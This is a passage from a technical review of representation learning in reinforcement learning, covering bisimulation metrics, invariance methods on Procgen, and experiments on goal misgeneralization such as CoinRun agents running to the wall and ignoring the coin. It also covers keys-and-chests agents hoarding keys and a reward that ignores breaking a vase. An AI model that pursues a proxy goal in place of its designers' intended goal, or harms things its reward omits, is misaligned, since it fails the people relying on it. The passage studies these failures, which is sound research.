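When the actor and critic have separate networks, a bisimulation loss can be applied to either one. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with the MICo loss, using PPO and two related algorithms, PPG and DCPG. PPG and DCPG periodically train the actor's encoder to predict values on large batches of data. All agents trained on 200 Procgen levels for 25 million steps.

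They measured how much each representation reveals about the identity of the training level. Let $Z_A$ be the actor's representation, $L$ the set of training levels, and $I(Z_A;L)$ the mutual information between the representation and the level. If no value exceeds $D/2$ in size, they bound the generalization gap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z_A;L)}.$$

An actor whose representation carries no information about the level would have no gap. The bound is loose when the representation carries more information. With 200 levels, $I(Z_A;L)$ is at most $\ln 200$, or about 5.3. If returns lie between 0 and 10, then $D=20$, and the bound allows a gap of up to 4.6 points for an actor that always recognizes its level.

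Separating PPO's actor and critic networks reduced the level information in the actor by 20% compared with a shared encoder and increased it in the critic by 35%. The separated version also performed better than a shared network with four times as many parameters.

MICo worked against this specialization. PPO's actor normally retained about 52% of the information about the level that was available in its observations, but it retained 85% when MICo was applied to it. The actor's representation also became less useful for identifying which action the agent had taken. One would expect this from a loss that arranges observations by their future rewards, since those rewards depend on the rest of the level.

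Garcin and colleagues report that applying MICo to the actor generally lowered returns. Applying it to PPO's critic also lowered returns, even though the critic's estimates became more informative about value. Because the critic's estimates enter the actor's updates, changing the critic also changes which states the agent visits. With MICo on the critic, agents tended to collect observations that were informative about value, which reduced their returns somewhat.

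PPO's returns rose sharply when the actor learned to predict advantages and the critic used MICo, although advantage prediction alone had made no noticeable difference and MICo alone had hurt performance. This combination is roughly DAAC with MICo added to the value network. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the actor's loss cancels the bias that MICo introduces into data collection. The result needs replication because it is one good result among many combinations of losses and algorithms.

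Data augmentation was more reliable, raising training and test returns for all three algorithms. Predicting the next representation helped PPG and DCPG but not PPO. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the actor benefits from features that stay the same across levels, and that it matters less which quantity those features predict.

### Learning from recorded games

*Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version of Procgen for agents that learn only from recorded data, with 5 million transitions from 200 levels of the 16 games. Its method, GSF, lets the designer choose what makes two observations similar.

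The designer picks a signal $c$, such as the reward or a count of future states and actions. For each training level, GSF learns the discounted sum of this signal under the policy $\mu$ that made the recordings:

$$G^\mu(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k c(x_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big].$$

It then ranks the observations within each level by $G^\mu$ and divides them into bins of equal size. A contrastive loss pulls together observations from corresponding bins, including those from different levels. If $c$ is the reward, the resulting similarity depends on future reward, as in bisimulation.

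Ranking removes differences of scale between levels. If every reward in one level were twice as large as in another, a bisimulation metric would separate matching situations, while GSF would put them in the same bin. But ranking can match situations that have little in common. The lowest-ranked tenth of observations from an easy level might include some where the agent is about to win, and GSF would group them with the lowest-ranked tenth from a level where the agent always loses.

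Mazoure and colleagues also give an example that counts against policy similarity. In two levels of Climber, the hidden states and values were nearly identical, but the same PPO policy took very different sequences of actions. Many Procgen levels have several good routes, so comparing actions can separate situations that an encoder should treat alike. This may partly explain PSE's poor scores with PPO.

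In the reported experiments, GSF outperformed earlier offline algorithms and representation losses on the full distribution of levels. Hand-designed image augmentation generalized poorly offline without another representation loss. GSF's performance supports choosing a suitable notion of similarity, but it isn't specific evidence for bisimulation, because GSF uses neither the bisimulation recursion nor the bisimulation distance. GSF also requires a label for the level each recording came from, which Procgen provides but many real datasets don't.

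### Mazes and the limits of invariance

In some games, an agent can't solve a level without using features that identify that level. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, argue that this is why invariance methods have brought little improvement in Maze and Heist. The positions of the walls distinguish one maze from another and also determine the correct route, so an adversary that removed everything specific to a level would remove the wall positions the agent needs to solve it.

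A maze whose walls and goal are invisible illustrates the problem. All mazes then look alike, so the observation is about as invariant as it can be. An agent with memory can still work out which training maze it is in by bumping into the walls, then follow the route it has memorized. Such an agent, trained on 128 mazes, solved 85% of them but did about as well as a random policy on new ones.

The argument covers only invariance to a level's appearance. A policy could still learn a rule that is the same in every maze, such as finding the shortest path through the visible corridors, and that rule would satisfy IRM's definition of invariance. But with only 200 mazes, a network can memorize the routes instead. A better encoder doesn't prevent this, because even an oracle encoder's output identifies the maze.

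Zisselman and colleagues looked for behaviour that is harder to memorize. They trained an agent to visit as many different states as possible. Its reward at each step grows with the distance between the current image and similar images from earlier in the episode. The gap in this reward between training and test levels was 1.7% in Maze, 8.5% in Jumper and 4.3% in Miner. For agents trained on the game's own reward, the gaps were 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. All figures come from four seeds and 200 training levels.

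ExpGen combines this explorer with an ensemble of agents trained in the ordinary way. When the agents in the ensemble agree on an action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, it follows the explorer until it reaches a place where they agree. In a new maze, the agents' memorized routes will often conflict at first, but most of the agents are likely to choose the same direction near the cheese.

After training on 200 levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best method. ExpGen's success rate in Heist was 74%. Both methods use an ensemble, but LEEP acts more or less at random when the ensemble's members disagree. ExpGen's gains come from changing what the agent does when it is uncertain. The agents in its ensemble were trained with plain PPO, without an invariance or bisimulation loss.

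### The strongest published results

Zisselman and colleagues report that ExpGen combined with IDAAC achieved the best results on the full Procgen suite as of 2023. This combination includes an invariance loss, IDAAC's adversarial loss, but that loss removes information about time and does not compare labelled environments as MISA and IRM do. The other strong methods, LEEP, PPG and DCPG, rely on ensembles or on how the policy and value function share information. None of these methods uses a bisimulation metric.

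The more recent study by Garcin and colleagues covers only variants of PPO, PPG and DCPG, so it doesn't change this ranking. Their implementation of PPG scored about 10% higher on test levels than the original, and their implementation of DCPG scored about 10% lower than its published results. Code alone can cause differences of that size, which are larger than CTRL's average gain over PPO in 13 of the 16 games. Garcin and colleagues did not compare their one successful use of MICo with IDAAC or ExpGen.

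## How bisimulation depends on the reward and keeps proxy features

The poor Procgen scores show how badly a network can learn a bisimulation metric, but even a network that learned one perfectly could keep proxy features. Its encoder would keep what affects the reward and drop the rest, and Zhang, McAllister and colleagues argue that it would then also suit other rewards. However, the encoder learns what affects the reward only from training situations, where a proxy feature may be indistinguishable from the goal.

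### Two claims about causal ancestors

The theory behind DBC links bisimulation to the causal ancestors of the reward, which are the variables that influence present or future reward, directly or through other variables. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues state in one theorem that the classes of bisimilar observations correspond to these ancestors, and in another that an encoder whose distances match the bisimulation metric contains information about all of them. They conclude that the encoder will work for any new reward whose causal ancestors are a subset of the original reward's.

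The proof of the second theorem shows that a change in a variable outside the ancestor set never affects the reward, so it produces a distance of 0, while a change in an ancestor "can" produce a positive distance. This is not enough for transfer, which requires every change that matters to the new reward to produce a positive distance.

For example, suppose the robot faces two switches and earns 1 at every step when they are in the same position. It can flip either switch or wait. "Both on" and "both off" give the same reward, and flipping either switch leads from both states to a mismatch. The two states are therefore bisimilar, and an exact encoder gives them the same vector. If the reward then changes to 1 whenever the first switch is on, that vector doesn't show whether the switch is on, even though the switch was already an ancestor of the old reward.

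The first theorem has the same weakness. It relies on a result by Zhang, Lyle and colleagues that keeping the reward's ancestors is enough for a valid abstraction. Bisimulation may still merge states further, as it does with the switches. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues also warn that a single training environment may not be enough to learn the smallest valid abstraction, and DBC uses no environment labels.

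The proof also concerns the full metric, which compares states under every action. DBC instead trains its encoder on the on-policy metric, which can merge even a state whose marker is on the left with one whose marker is on the right.

### From walking to standing and running

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested reward transfer once. They trained an encoder on Walker Walk, where a simulated two-legged body has to walk, with coloured circles drifting in the background. They froze the encoder and trained SAC on top of it with two new rewards, one for standing and one for running. They report learning curves from ten seeds and conclude that the representation was sufficient for both tasks.

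This is a mild test of the theorem, because standing depends on the height and tilt of the torso, which also matter for walking, and running mostly requires more forward speed. An encoder that kept everything about the body would pass, whether or not it singled out the causal ancestors of the reward. A harder test would use a new reward that distinguishes states the old reward does not, as in the switches example.

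Zhang, McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder trained for walking will not help a robot pick up objects, because the encoder will ignore the objects, which don't affect the walking reward. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* argues more generally that reward-based representations may discard features that are essential for control in another task.

### What a reward difference can tell an encoder

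The metric depends on reward only through absolute differences between states, and Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the largest difference in expected reward sets an upper bound on every on-policy distance. Until the robot finds its first reward, it has seen no such differences, so the metric does not train the encoder to keep either the goal or a proxy for it.

Bisimulation metrics also ignore the sign of reward differences. If a coin's reward changes from 1 to −1, every absolute reward difference stays the same, and so does every distance in the full metric. The same holds for the on-policy metric as long as the policy does not change. An encoder can thus record exactly where the coin is without recording whether the agent should approach or avoid it, which depends on the policy and the critic.

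### The coin and the wall

Suppose a robot in a corridor moves right one cell per step until it reaches the wall at the end, where it stays. It earns a reward of 1 only when it first reaches its goal. The intended goal is a coin, but in training the coin always lies at the wall.

With deterministic movement, the on-policy distance between two states is a weighted sum of the differences between their future rewards:

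$$d(i,j) = (1-c)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c^t\,\big|r_t^{(i)} - r_t^{(j)}\big|.$$

If $c=0.5$ and the coin is one step away in one state and three steps away in another, the reward sequences are $1,0,0$ and $0,0,1$. They differ at the first and third steps, so the distance is $0.5 \times (1+0.25) = 0.625$. In training, a reward for reaching the wall produces the same two sequences and therefore the same distance.

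At test time, the coin can be elsewhere. Suppose the wall is three steps away in both states, but the coin is one step away in the first and three steps away in the second. The coin reward still gives a distance of 0.625 between the states. Under the wall reward, both states have the reward sequence $0,0,1$, so the distance is 0.

| States compared | Distance under coin reward | Distance under wall reward |
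|---|---|---|
| Training: coin and wall 1 step away, or 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Training: coin and wall 1 step away, or 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Training: coin and wall 2 steps away, or 3 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Test: coin 1 step away, or 3; wall 3 steps away in both | 0.625 | 0 |

Encoders that fit the training distances exactly are easy to write down. Let $k$ be the number of steps to the goal. The encoder outputs a vector with $0.5^k$ in coordinate $k$ and 0 everywhere else, except when the robot is at the end of the corridor, where it outputs the zero vector. The L1 distances between these vectors match every training distance. The encoder is right at test if $k$ counts the steps to the coin, but it gives the two test states the same vector if $k$ counts the steps to the wall. A third encoder could concatenate both vectors, each multiplied by 0.5. It would also fit the training distances exactly,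 and its test distance would be 0.3125.

The metric loss can't distinguish between these encoders, even with more data from the same levels. The full metric couldn't either, unless one of the robot's actions could move the coin away from the wall.

This is consistent with the theorem that bisimulation ignores variables outside the ancestor set. The exact metric for the coin reward, defined over all possible coin positions, gives the right test distance, but training never visits the states where that metric differs from the one for the wall reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues describe the representation as robust to spurious correlations, but their argument applies to an encoder that matches the metric in every state, including the unvisited ones.

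### A proxy that is a means to the reward

Some proxies help the agent earn reward. Suppose a locked gate stands between the robot and the marker, and the robot needs a key to open it. The robot reaches the marker on its third step if it has the key and never reaches it otherwise. At $c=0.5$, the distance between the states with and without the key is $0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, so the encoder should keep the key. It should also keep the marker's position, because that determines when the reward arrives.

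The policy must use both features to earn the reward, but it can still place the wrong value on keys. If every key in training opened a gate, collecting every key was optimal, and an agent may keep collecting them when there are more keys than gates.

An exact metric would help here because a second key that opens nothing does not affect the reward, so the states with and without it have distance 0. A policy that received only the encoder's output could not detour to collect it. But the encoder can learn to ignore surplus keys only from levels that contain them, and in those levels a detour would also delay the reward for an agent trained without a metric.

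### A proxy that training never separates from the goal

When the coin is always at the wall during training, an encoder that matches the training distances must keep at least one feature that locates the reward. It may keep the wall, the coin or both.

If the encoder keeps both the coin and the wall, the policy can earn full return in training by using either one. If the encoder drops the coin, the policy has to use the wall, even if it would have learned to use the coin in another training run. Freezing such an encoder makes the error hard to correct. New levels with the coin in the middle would supply the missing reward signal, but the policy couldn't use that signal because the encoder's output leaves out the coin.

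The encoder could also drop the wall and keep the coin, which would protect the agent from this proxy, but the metric does not favour that outcome. A narrow representation probably tends to keep whichever feature is easier to extract from the image, and the wall may be easier because it is larger than the coin. This is a guess about how networks learn, and it does not follow from bisimulation.

In an actual agent, the critic's loss and any prediction losses also train the encoder. They may keep information about the coin for reasons unrelated to the reward, since it might help predict the next representation. So a plain agent, or one with a self-prediction loss, could keep this intended feature when a strong metric loss would remove it.

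### A proxy separated in a few environments

Suppose one training level in 100 puts the coin one step away and the wall three steps away. The data now contain a little evidence against the wall encoder. About 2% of random pairs of states include one from such a level. On those pairs, the wall encoder's squared error against the true distance is at most $0.625^2$, or about 0.39, so its average squared error over all pairs is below 0.008.

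Gradient descent may still reduce this error, and the encoder would then keep the coin. The encoder could also memorize what is unusual about the few exceptional levels. An exact encoder would drop the wall where it doesn't affect when the robot reaches the coin, but an encoder that kept both the coin and the wall could fit most of the data equally well.

The metric does receive some evidence here that the return does not provide. The coin lies on the way to the wall, so a robot that always walks right collects it in every level and earns the full reward. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the level need not distinguish the two goals, because the same behaviour can be optimal for both. But the reward arrives after one step instead of three, and this difference in timing trains the encoder to locate the coin. (The critic learns from the same timing. With $\gamma=0.5$, the two states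 in the last row of the table have values of 1 and 0.25 under the coin reward, so an agent without a metric loss also has a reason to represent the coin.)

Learning to go to the coin requires a different kind of level, in which the coin is off the path to the wall. If one level in 100 puts the coin to the robot's left, a policy that always walks right loses the reward in that level and earns 0.99 on average instead of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result about rare distinguishing levels still applies. Representing the coin perfectly makes the right policy possible, but an optimizer that tolerates a loss of 0.01 in average reward can still return the policy that always walks right.

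### A reward function that is itself a proxy

The reward was correct in the cases so far, but a designer can also write a reward that captures only part of what they want. Suppose a vase stands beside the corridor, and the designer wants the robot to reach the marker without breaking the vase, but the reward depends only on reaching the marker. If the vase doesn't get in the robot's way, two images that differ only in whether the vase is broken have a bisimulation distance of 0.

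A bisimulation encoder will therefore keep information about the marker, because the written reward depends on it, and drop information about the vase. The policy must use the marker to earn a high return, and it cannot use the vase because two situations that differ only in the vase have the same representation. Better metric learning makes this worse, since a less accurate encoder might have kept some information about the vase.

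The highway experiment with DBC comes close to this case, because the penalty for a typical crash was smaller than the reward for one metre of progress. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn more generally that removing information the agent treats as irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen situations. If the designer later adds a penalty for broken vases, a frozen encoder fails for the same reason that an encoder trained for walking fails at picking up objects.

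The agent competently pursues the reward it received, so this is not goal misgeneralization in the sense of Langosco and Shah. Invariance across environments wouldn't help, because the reward as written doesn't depend on the vase in any of them.

### Removing or replacing the reward term

If the reward ties the encoder to a proxy, one option is to learn the metric without the reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) does this for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type of world model that predicts future representations instead of future images. Such models can give too much weight to backgrounds, which change slowly and are easy to predict. The baseline, DINO-WM, predicts the features of a large pretrained image network. JEPA-Bisim adds a small encoder that compresses these features from 384 numbers per image patch to 32.

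With $w$ for the compressed representation and $T$ for the learned dynamics model, the bisimulation loss for two states is

$$\Big(\|w-w'\|_2 - \gamma\,\big\|T(w,a)-T(w',a')\big\|_2\Big)^2.$$

Without the reward term, the only bounded metric that satisfies the bisimulation recursion assigns zero distance to every pair of states. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two states, the recursion gives $D \leq \gamma D$, which is possible only if $D=0$. This counts against the argument by Toso and colleagues that the reward term is not essential because the transition term alone identifies states that evolve in similar ways.

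To prevent the encoder from collapsing, Toso and colleagues use a regularizer that requires the representation to vary across a batch of images. The differences that the representation keeps therefore depend on the regularizer, the dynamics loss and the pretrained features. They found that the direction in which the pretrained features vary most mainly encodes the background, so they don't require the new representation to vary along its leading direction. Like the choice of an image augmentation, this relies on the designer's judgement about what is irrelevant. After 50 epochs with a standard regularizer, the encoder still represented identical states differently when their backgrounds differed. This difference shrank after another 40 epochs with the modified regularizer, although the extra training may have contributed.

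The same problem affects their theoretical guarantee, which bounds the difference in planning cost between two states by the product of a constant, the planning horizon and the reward-free distance. If that distance is 0 for every pair, the theorem's assumptions force the encoder to give all states the same vector, and the bound holds but is uninformative.

The model does help when backgrounds change. A person supplies an image of the goal, and the planner samples action sequences, predicts where each leads, and repeatedly refines the ones that end closest to the goal image in representation space. In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a location in a maze, JEPA-Bisim succeeded 78% of the time on the original background and DINO-WM 80%. Averaged over five visual changes, DINO-WM lost 21.5% of its original success rate, and JEPA-Bisim lost none. Randomizing the backgrounds in 40% of DINO-WM's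 training data reduced its drop to 7.8%.

In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, both models trained on only 1,000 samples. Without visual changes, JEPA-Bisim succeeded in 36% of episodes and DINO-WM in 48%. With the changes, their average success rates fell to about 33% and 25%, relative drops of 7.8% and 47.6%. Each condition had 50 episodes, so small differences between conditions mean little.

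All of these changes affected the background or added moving dots that did not touch the agent. None separated a goal from a proxy. Toso and colleagues also added a reward predictor and found that its error quickly fell to almost zero, which they take as evidence that the reward adds little. The error would also fall quickly if the random movements that made up the training data rarely earned a reward.

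Dropping the reward moves the proxy problem to the goal image. If that image shows the robot standing on a coin at the wall, the goal could be either the coin or the place. The planner will steer the robot to the state whose representation best matches that of the goal image. As with inverse models, the encoder may keep the wall, which limits where the robot can go, and lose a coin that never affects the robot's movement.

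Action-bisimulation replaces the reward difference with the distance between two states' representations in an encoder trained through a one-step inverse model, so the recursion has a base term without the reward. Rudolph and colleagues note that their convergence theorem holds even if this encoder maps every state to zero, so the result still depends on what the encoder learns. For goals outside the agent's control, they suggest adding a separate channel for task information or training an ordinary bisimulation metric on top. Both options reintroduce the reward, and therefore the ambiguity about whether the agent is rewarded for reaching the coin or the wall.

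Another variant keeps the reward term but changes it to avoid collapse. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) compares predicted rewards instead of observed ones and proves that the expected spread of distances stays positive where the true reward is zero. The proof relies on random error in the reward model, which can keep states apart but contains no information about whether the coin or the wall is the goal.

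*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* offers a reward-free alternative based on empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future. The agent learns skills that can be told apart by their outcomes, and the representation keeps the information needed to do so. Under certain assumptions, the representation preserves every feature relevant to control, which the paper describes as a more generalizable analogue of bisimulation. If the coin disappears when the robot touches it, the robot controls whether the coin is there, so this representation could keep both the coin and the wall. A policy trained on the original levels could still head for either one.

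## Tests of whether agents adopt a proxy goal

Theory does not determine whether an agent trained with the coin at the wall will head for the coin or the wall. Several experiments have tested this by moving the goal after training, mostly with agents trained without any of the representation losses discussed so far.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues modified CoinRun so that the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. They trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, compared with Procgen's usual 200 levels and 25 million steps. They then moved the coin to random accessible places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

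They scored two kinds of failure separately. On levels like those in training, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck, which is a capability failure. On levels with a moved coin, they counted how often it reached the end without the coin, which is goal misgeneralization. Because an agent running to the right may touch the coin by accident, they also measured how often a policy that ignores the coin would collect it. The trained agent missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin apparently had some influence on its behaviour.

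Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. If the training set had its usual size of about 100,000 levels, 2% was about 2,000 levels. In a standard Procgen training set of 200 levels, 2% would be four levels, which a network could memorize.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, using ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes for each. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so it seems to have collected coins only by accident. When they trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, it learned to collect coins everywhere.

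### Mazes, keys and chests

Varying the goal's location near its usual position helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

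A second maze tested appearance instead of position. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, it went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting cases where the line blocked the way. This shows that the agent generalized from colour, but the training reward doesn't determine whether colour or shape was the right feature.

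In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Keys are needed to get the reward, unlike the end of the level in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it came across them more often than rewards.

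### One encoder with two proxies

In the CoinRun agent, the actor and the critic shared a convolutional encoder but learned different proxies. The critic assigned much higher values to images from the end of the level than to others, and across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the end wall to test whether the actor had learned to go to the wall or to go right. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. They call the actor's goal of moving right a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

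This matters for representation methods because testing the encoder alone could not have revealed both proxies. The encoder retained enough information for the critic to detect the wall and for the actor to keep moving right, but which feature guided the agent's behaviour depended on the layers above the encoder.

Langosco and colleagues also checked their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on a small grid. They generated paths from fixed rules and calculated the probability that each came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random. This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in the game experiments they counted where the agent went.

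### Failures that a better encoder would not fix

Two of the examples from Shah and colleagues have no visual noise. The agent receives a grid that marks the type of object in every cell, which is roughly what an oracle encoder would provide.

In the first, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn no reward, but they destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. Even in the short episodes, apples earned rewards and shields never did, but this evidence against the proxy wasn't enough.

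In the second, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when few remain. Early on, the agent is so unskilled that chopping faster is always better. Once it becomes skilled, it clears the grid of trees and earns almost nothing for a long time before it learns to chop more slowly. The agent's own progress created the situations that separated "chop sustainably" from "chop as fast as possible", without anyone moving the goal.

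The training of the agent that followed a partner between coloured spheres included an auxiliary loss for predicting the partner's relative position, although no reward depended on following the partner. This loss trains the network to represent the feature that became the proxy. The agent might have followed its partner without the loss, since doing so revealed the correct order, but the published example doesn't include a version trained that way.

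### Why average return permits a proxy

Training on more levels that separate the goal from the proxy helps, but such levels may be rare, and the designer may not know which ones they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study whether a different training objective can make better use of the few that exist.

They describe training and deployment as two distributions over levels. A small share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, which means that some optimal policy for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return under the true goal. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Instead of return, they consider regret, the shortfall from the best possible return in the same level:

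$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Like the robot that always walks right, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses little average return if the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes. But if reaching the cheese is worth 1 and the mouse never meets it on the way to the corner, its regret in each of those mazes is 1. An adversary that chooses levels to maximize regret will choose only those mazes, so the policy's average regret will be 1, the highest possible.

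Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, when the policy sees the whole level, coming within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum guarantees an expected return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, and an approximate solution has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including rare ones. A weaker guarantee holds if the agent sees only part of the level.

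An adversary that minimized return instead might choose mazes where the cheese is walled off. No policy can earn any return in these mazes, so the mouse learns nothing from them and their regret is 0. A regret-maximizing adversary therefore avoids them.

### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games with 15 by 15 grids. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in testing. As in the grids of Shah and colleagues, the agent receives the objects' positions instead of an image.

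Standard training, called domain randomization, drew levels from the training distribution. The two regret-based methods used an adversary that repeatedly sampled levels, estimated the agent's regret in each, and kept those with the highest estimates for further training. Robust prioritized level replay can only reuse levels it has sampled, while ACCEL also makes random edits to levels. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

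Agents given standard training pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. These agents did well on ordinary levels and earned high returns under the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, so they had not failed to learn. Every regret-based method trained agents to pursue the true goal in the corner game with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL did best when a graph algorithm supplied the exact maximum return for each level. Its agents then generalized well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. ACCEL also succeeded in a test with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution, as long as its edits could create them.

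The method is weakest when regret must be estimated without such an algorithm. The practical estimator subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in the level. If a mouse has never found the cheese in a maze, both numbers are 0, so the estimated regret is 0 even though the true regret is at its largest. In the corner game, the mouse may find the cheese by chance, which corrects the estimate. In the test version of keys and chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, and ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse there than standard training.

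The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If a designer forgot to specify what should happen there, the adversary would train the agent more on the mistake.

### Predicting which proxy an agent learns

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) study which features an agent generalizes from. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, then trained some of them on a second object. For the main analysis, they tested each of 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

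The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often an agent picks one object over the other. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Since both studies used convolutional networks, a general rule such as networks preferring shape can't predict the proxy in a new task.

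Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent developed a much weaker preference for the second goal's new feature. Something similar could happen if a designer adds levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal after the agent has already learned the proxy, but this is an extrapolation, because Brown and Young changed the rewarded object instead of correcting a proxy. Their model of how such preferences develop predicts behaviour from the training history, but it isn't a method for preventing the wrong goal.

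Other proposals bring in information from outside the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses feedback from a language model, which could in principle identify the intended goal even if every training level leaves it ambiguous. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose targets and plan towards them, and argues that using an estimator to reject bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization. This should help when the agent proposes targets it can't reach. But the end of a CoinRun level is reachable, so a feasibility check alone would accept it.

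### The nearest tests of representation methods

A limited search found no study that tested whether agents trained with a bisimulation metric, an invariance penalty or an inverse model pursue the intended goal or a proxy. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help, but they didn't test this. Sonar and colleagues changed the colour of a key while the agent's goal stayed the same, so their experiment tested the effect of a distractor. The cart-pole experiment with a rescaled copy of a state variable tested the effect of a spurious feature.

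*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment on correlated features in control. They gave each robot in the DeepMind Control suite two versions with slightly different bodies, which need different control policies. Version A was blue in 95% of training episodes and green in the rest, while version B was green in 95% and blue in the rest. At test time, they reversed or removed the correlation. An agent that used colour to tell the bodies apart would then often control the robot as if it had the other body.

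Their method, CMID, trains each coordinate of the representation to be independent of the others, given that coordinate's previous value and the previous action. Plain independence would be the wrong requirement, because colour and body shape really are correlated in the data. Colour stays fixed during an episode, however, so once the previous colour is known, the body's shape adds nothing to a prediction of the present colour. To enforce the condition, CMID takes a real representation and replaces all but one coordinate with those from a sample that has a similar history. A classifier learns to tell real from altered vectors, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. (A coordinate that mixed colour and pole length would also satisfy the exact condition, since neither changes during an episode. So the condition alone doesn't explain why the trained encoder separated them.)

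Adding CMID to SVEA raised the average return after the change by 77%, with five seeds per task, and it also outperformed DrQ, CURL and an earlier disentanglement method. On cart-pole, Dunion and colleagues also tested 216 unseen colours:

| Return on cart-pole with unseen colours | SVEA | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|
| Worst colour | 166 ± 14 | 379 ± 70 |
| Average colour | 220 ± 27 | 692 ± 166 |
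| Best colour | 589 ± 87 | 834 ± 106 |

CMID needs no environment labels, but it increased running time by 67% on average. The results are good evidence that a representation loss can weaken a shortcut when 5% of episodes contradict it. They are weaker evidence about proxy goals, because the reward was the same for both bodies and colour never marked a competing destination. A robot that applies the wrong control policy fails because it lacks capability rather than because it pursues a proxy goal. The comparison also included no bisimulation method or invariance penalty.

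*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* directly examines what a bisimulation encoder keeps. The encoder mainly captured the features that the reward depends on, as the theory predicts. But when the noise became correlated over time, the representation varied much more with the noise, which the paper attributes mostly to the learned transition model. An exact metric would ignore such noise, but a learned encoder may not, so a test of proxy goals has to check separately whether the encoder removed the background.

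### What each approach requires

The approaches need different things from the designer. The table assumes that the reward is correct wherever the agent trains.

| Approach | Environment labels | Evidence that separates goal from proxy | Control over levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | No | Enough distinguishing levels: 1% to 10% in the grid worlds, and 2% helped greatly in CoinRun | Only to add such levels |
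| Robust prioritized level replay | No | A few distinguishing levels | The agent must be able to replay chosen levels |
| ACCEL | No | A few, or none if edits can create them | The adversary must be able to edit levels |
| Invariance penalties | Yes | The proxy's relation to the reward must differ between labelled groups | No |
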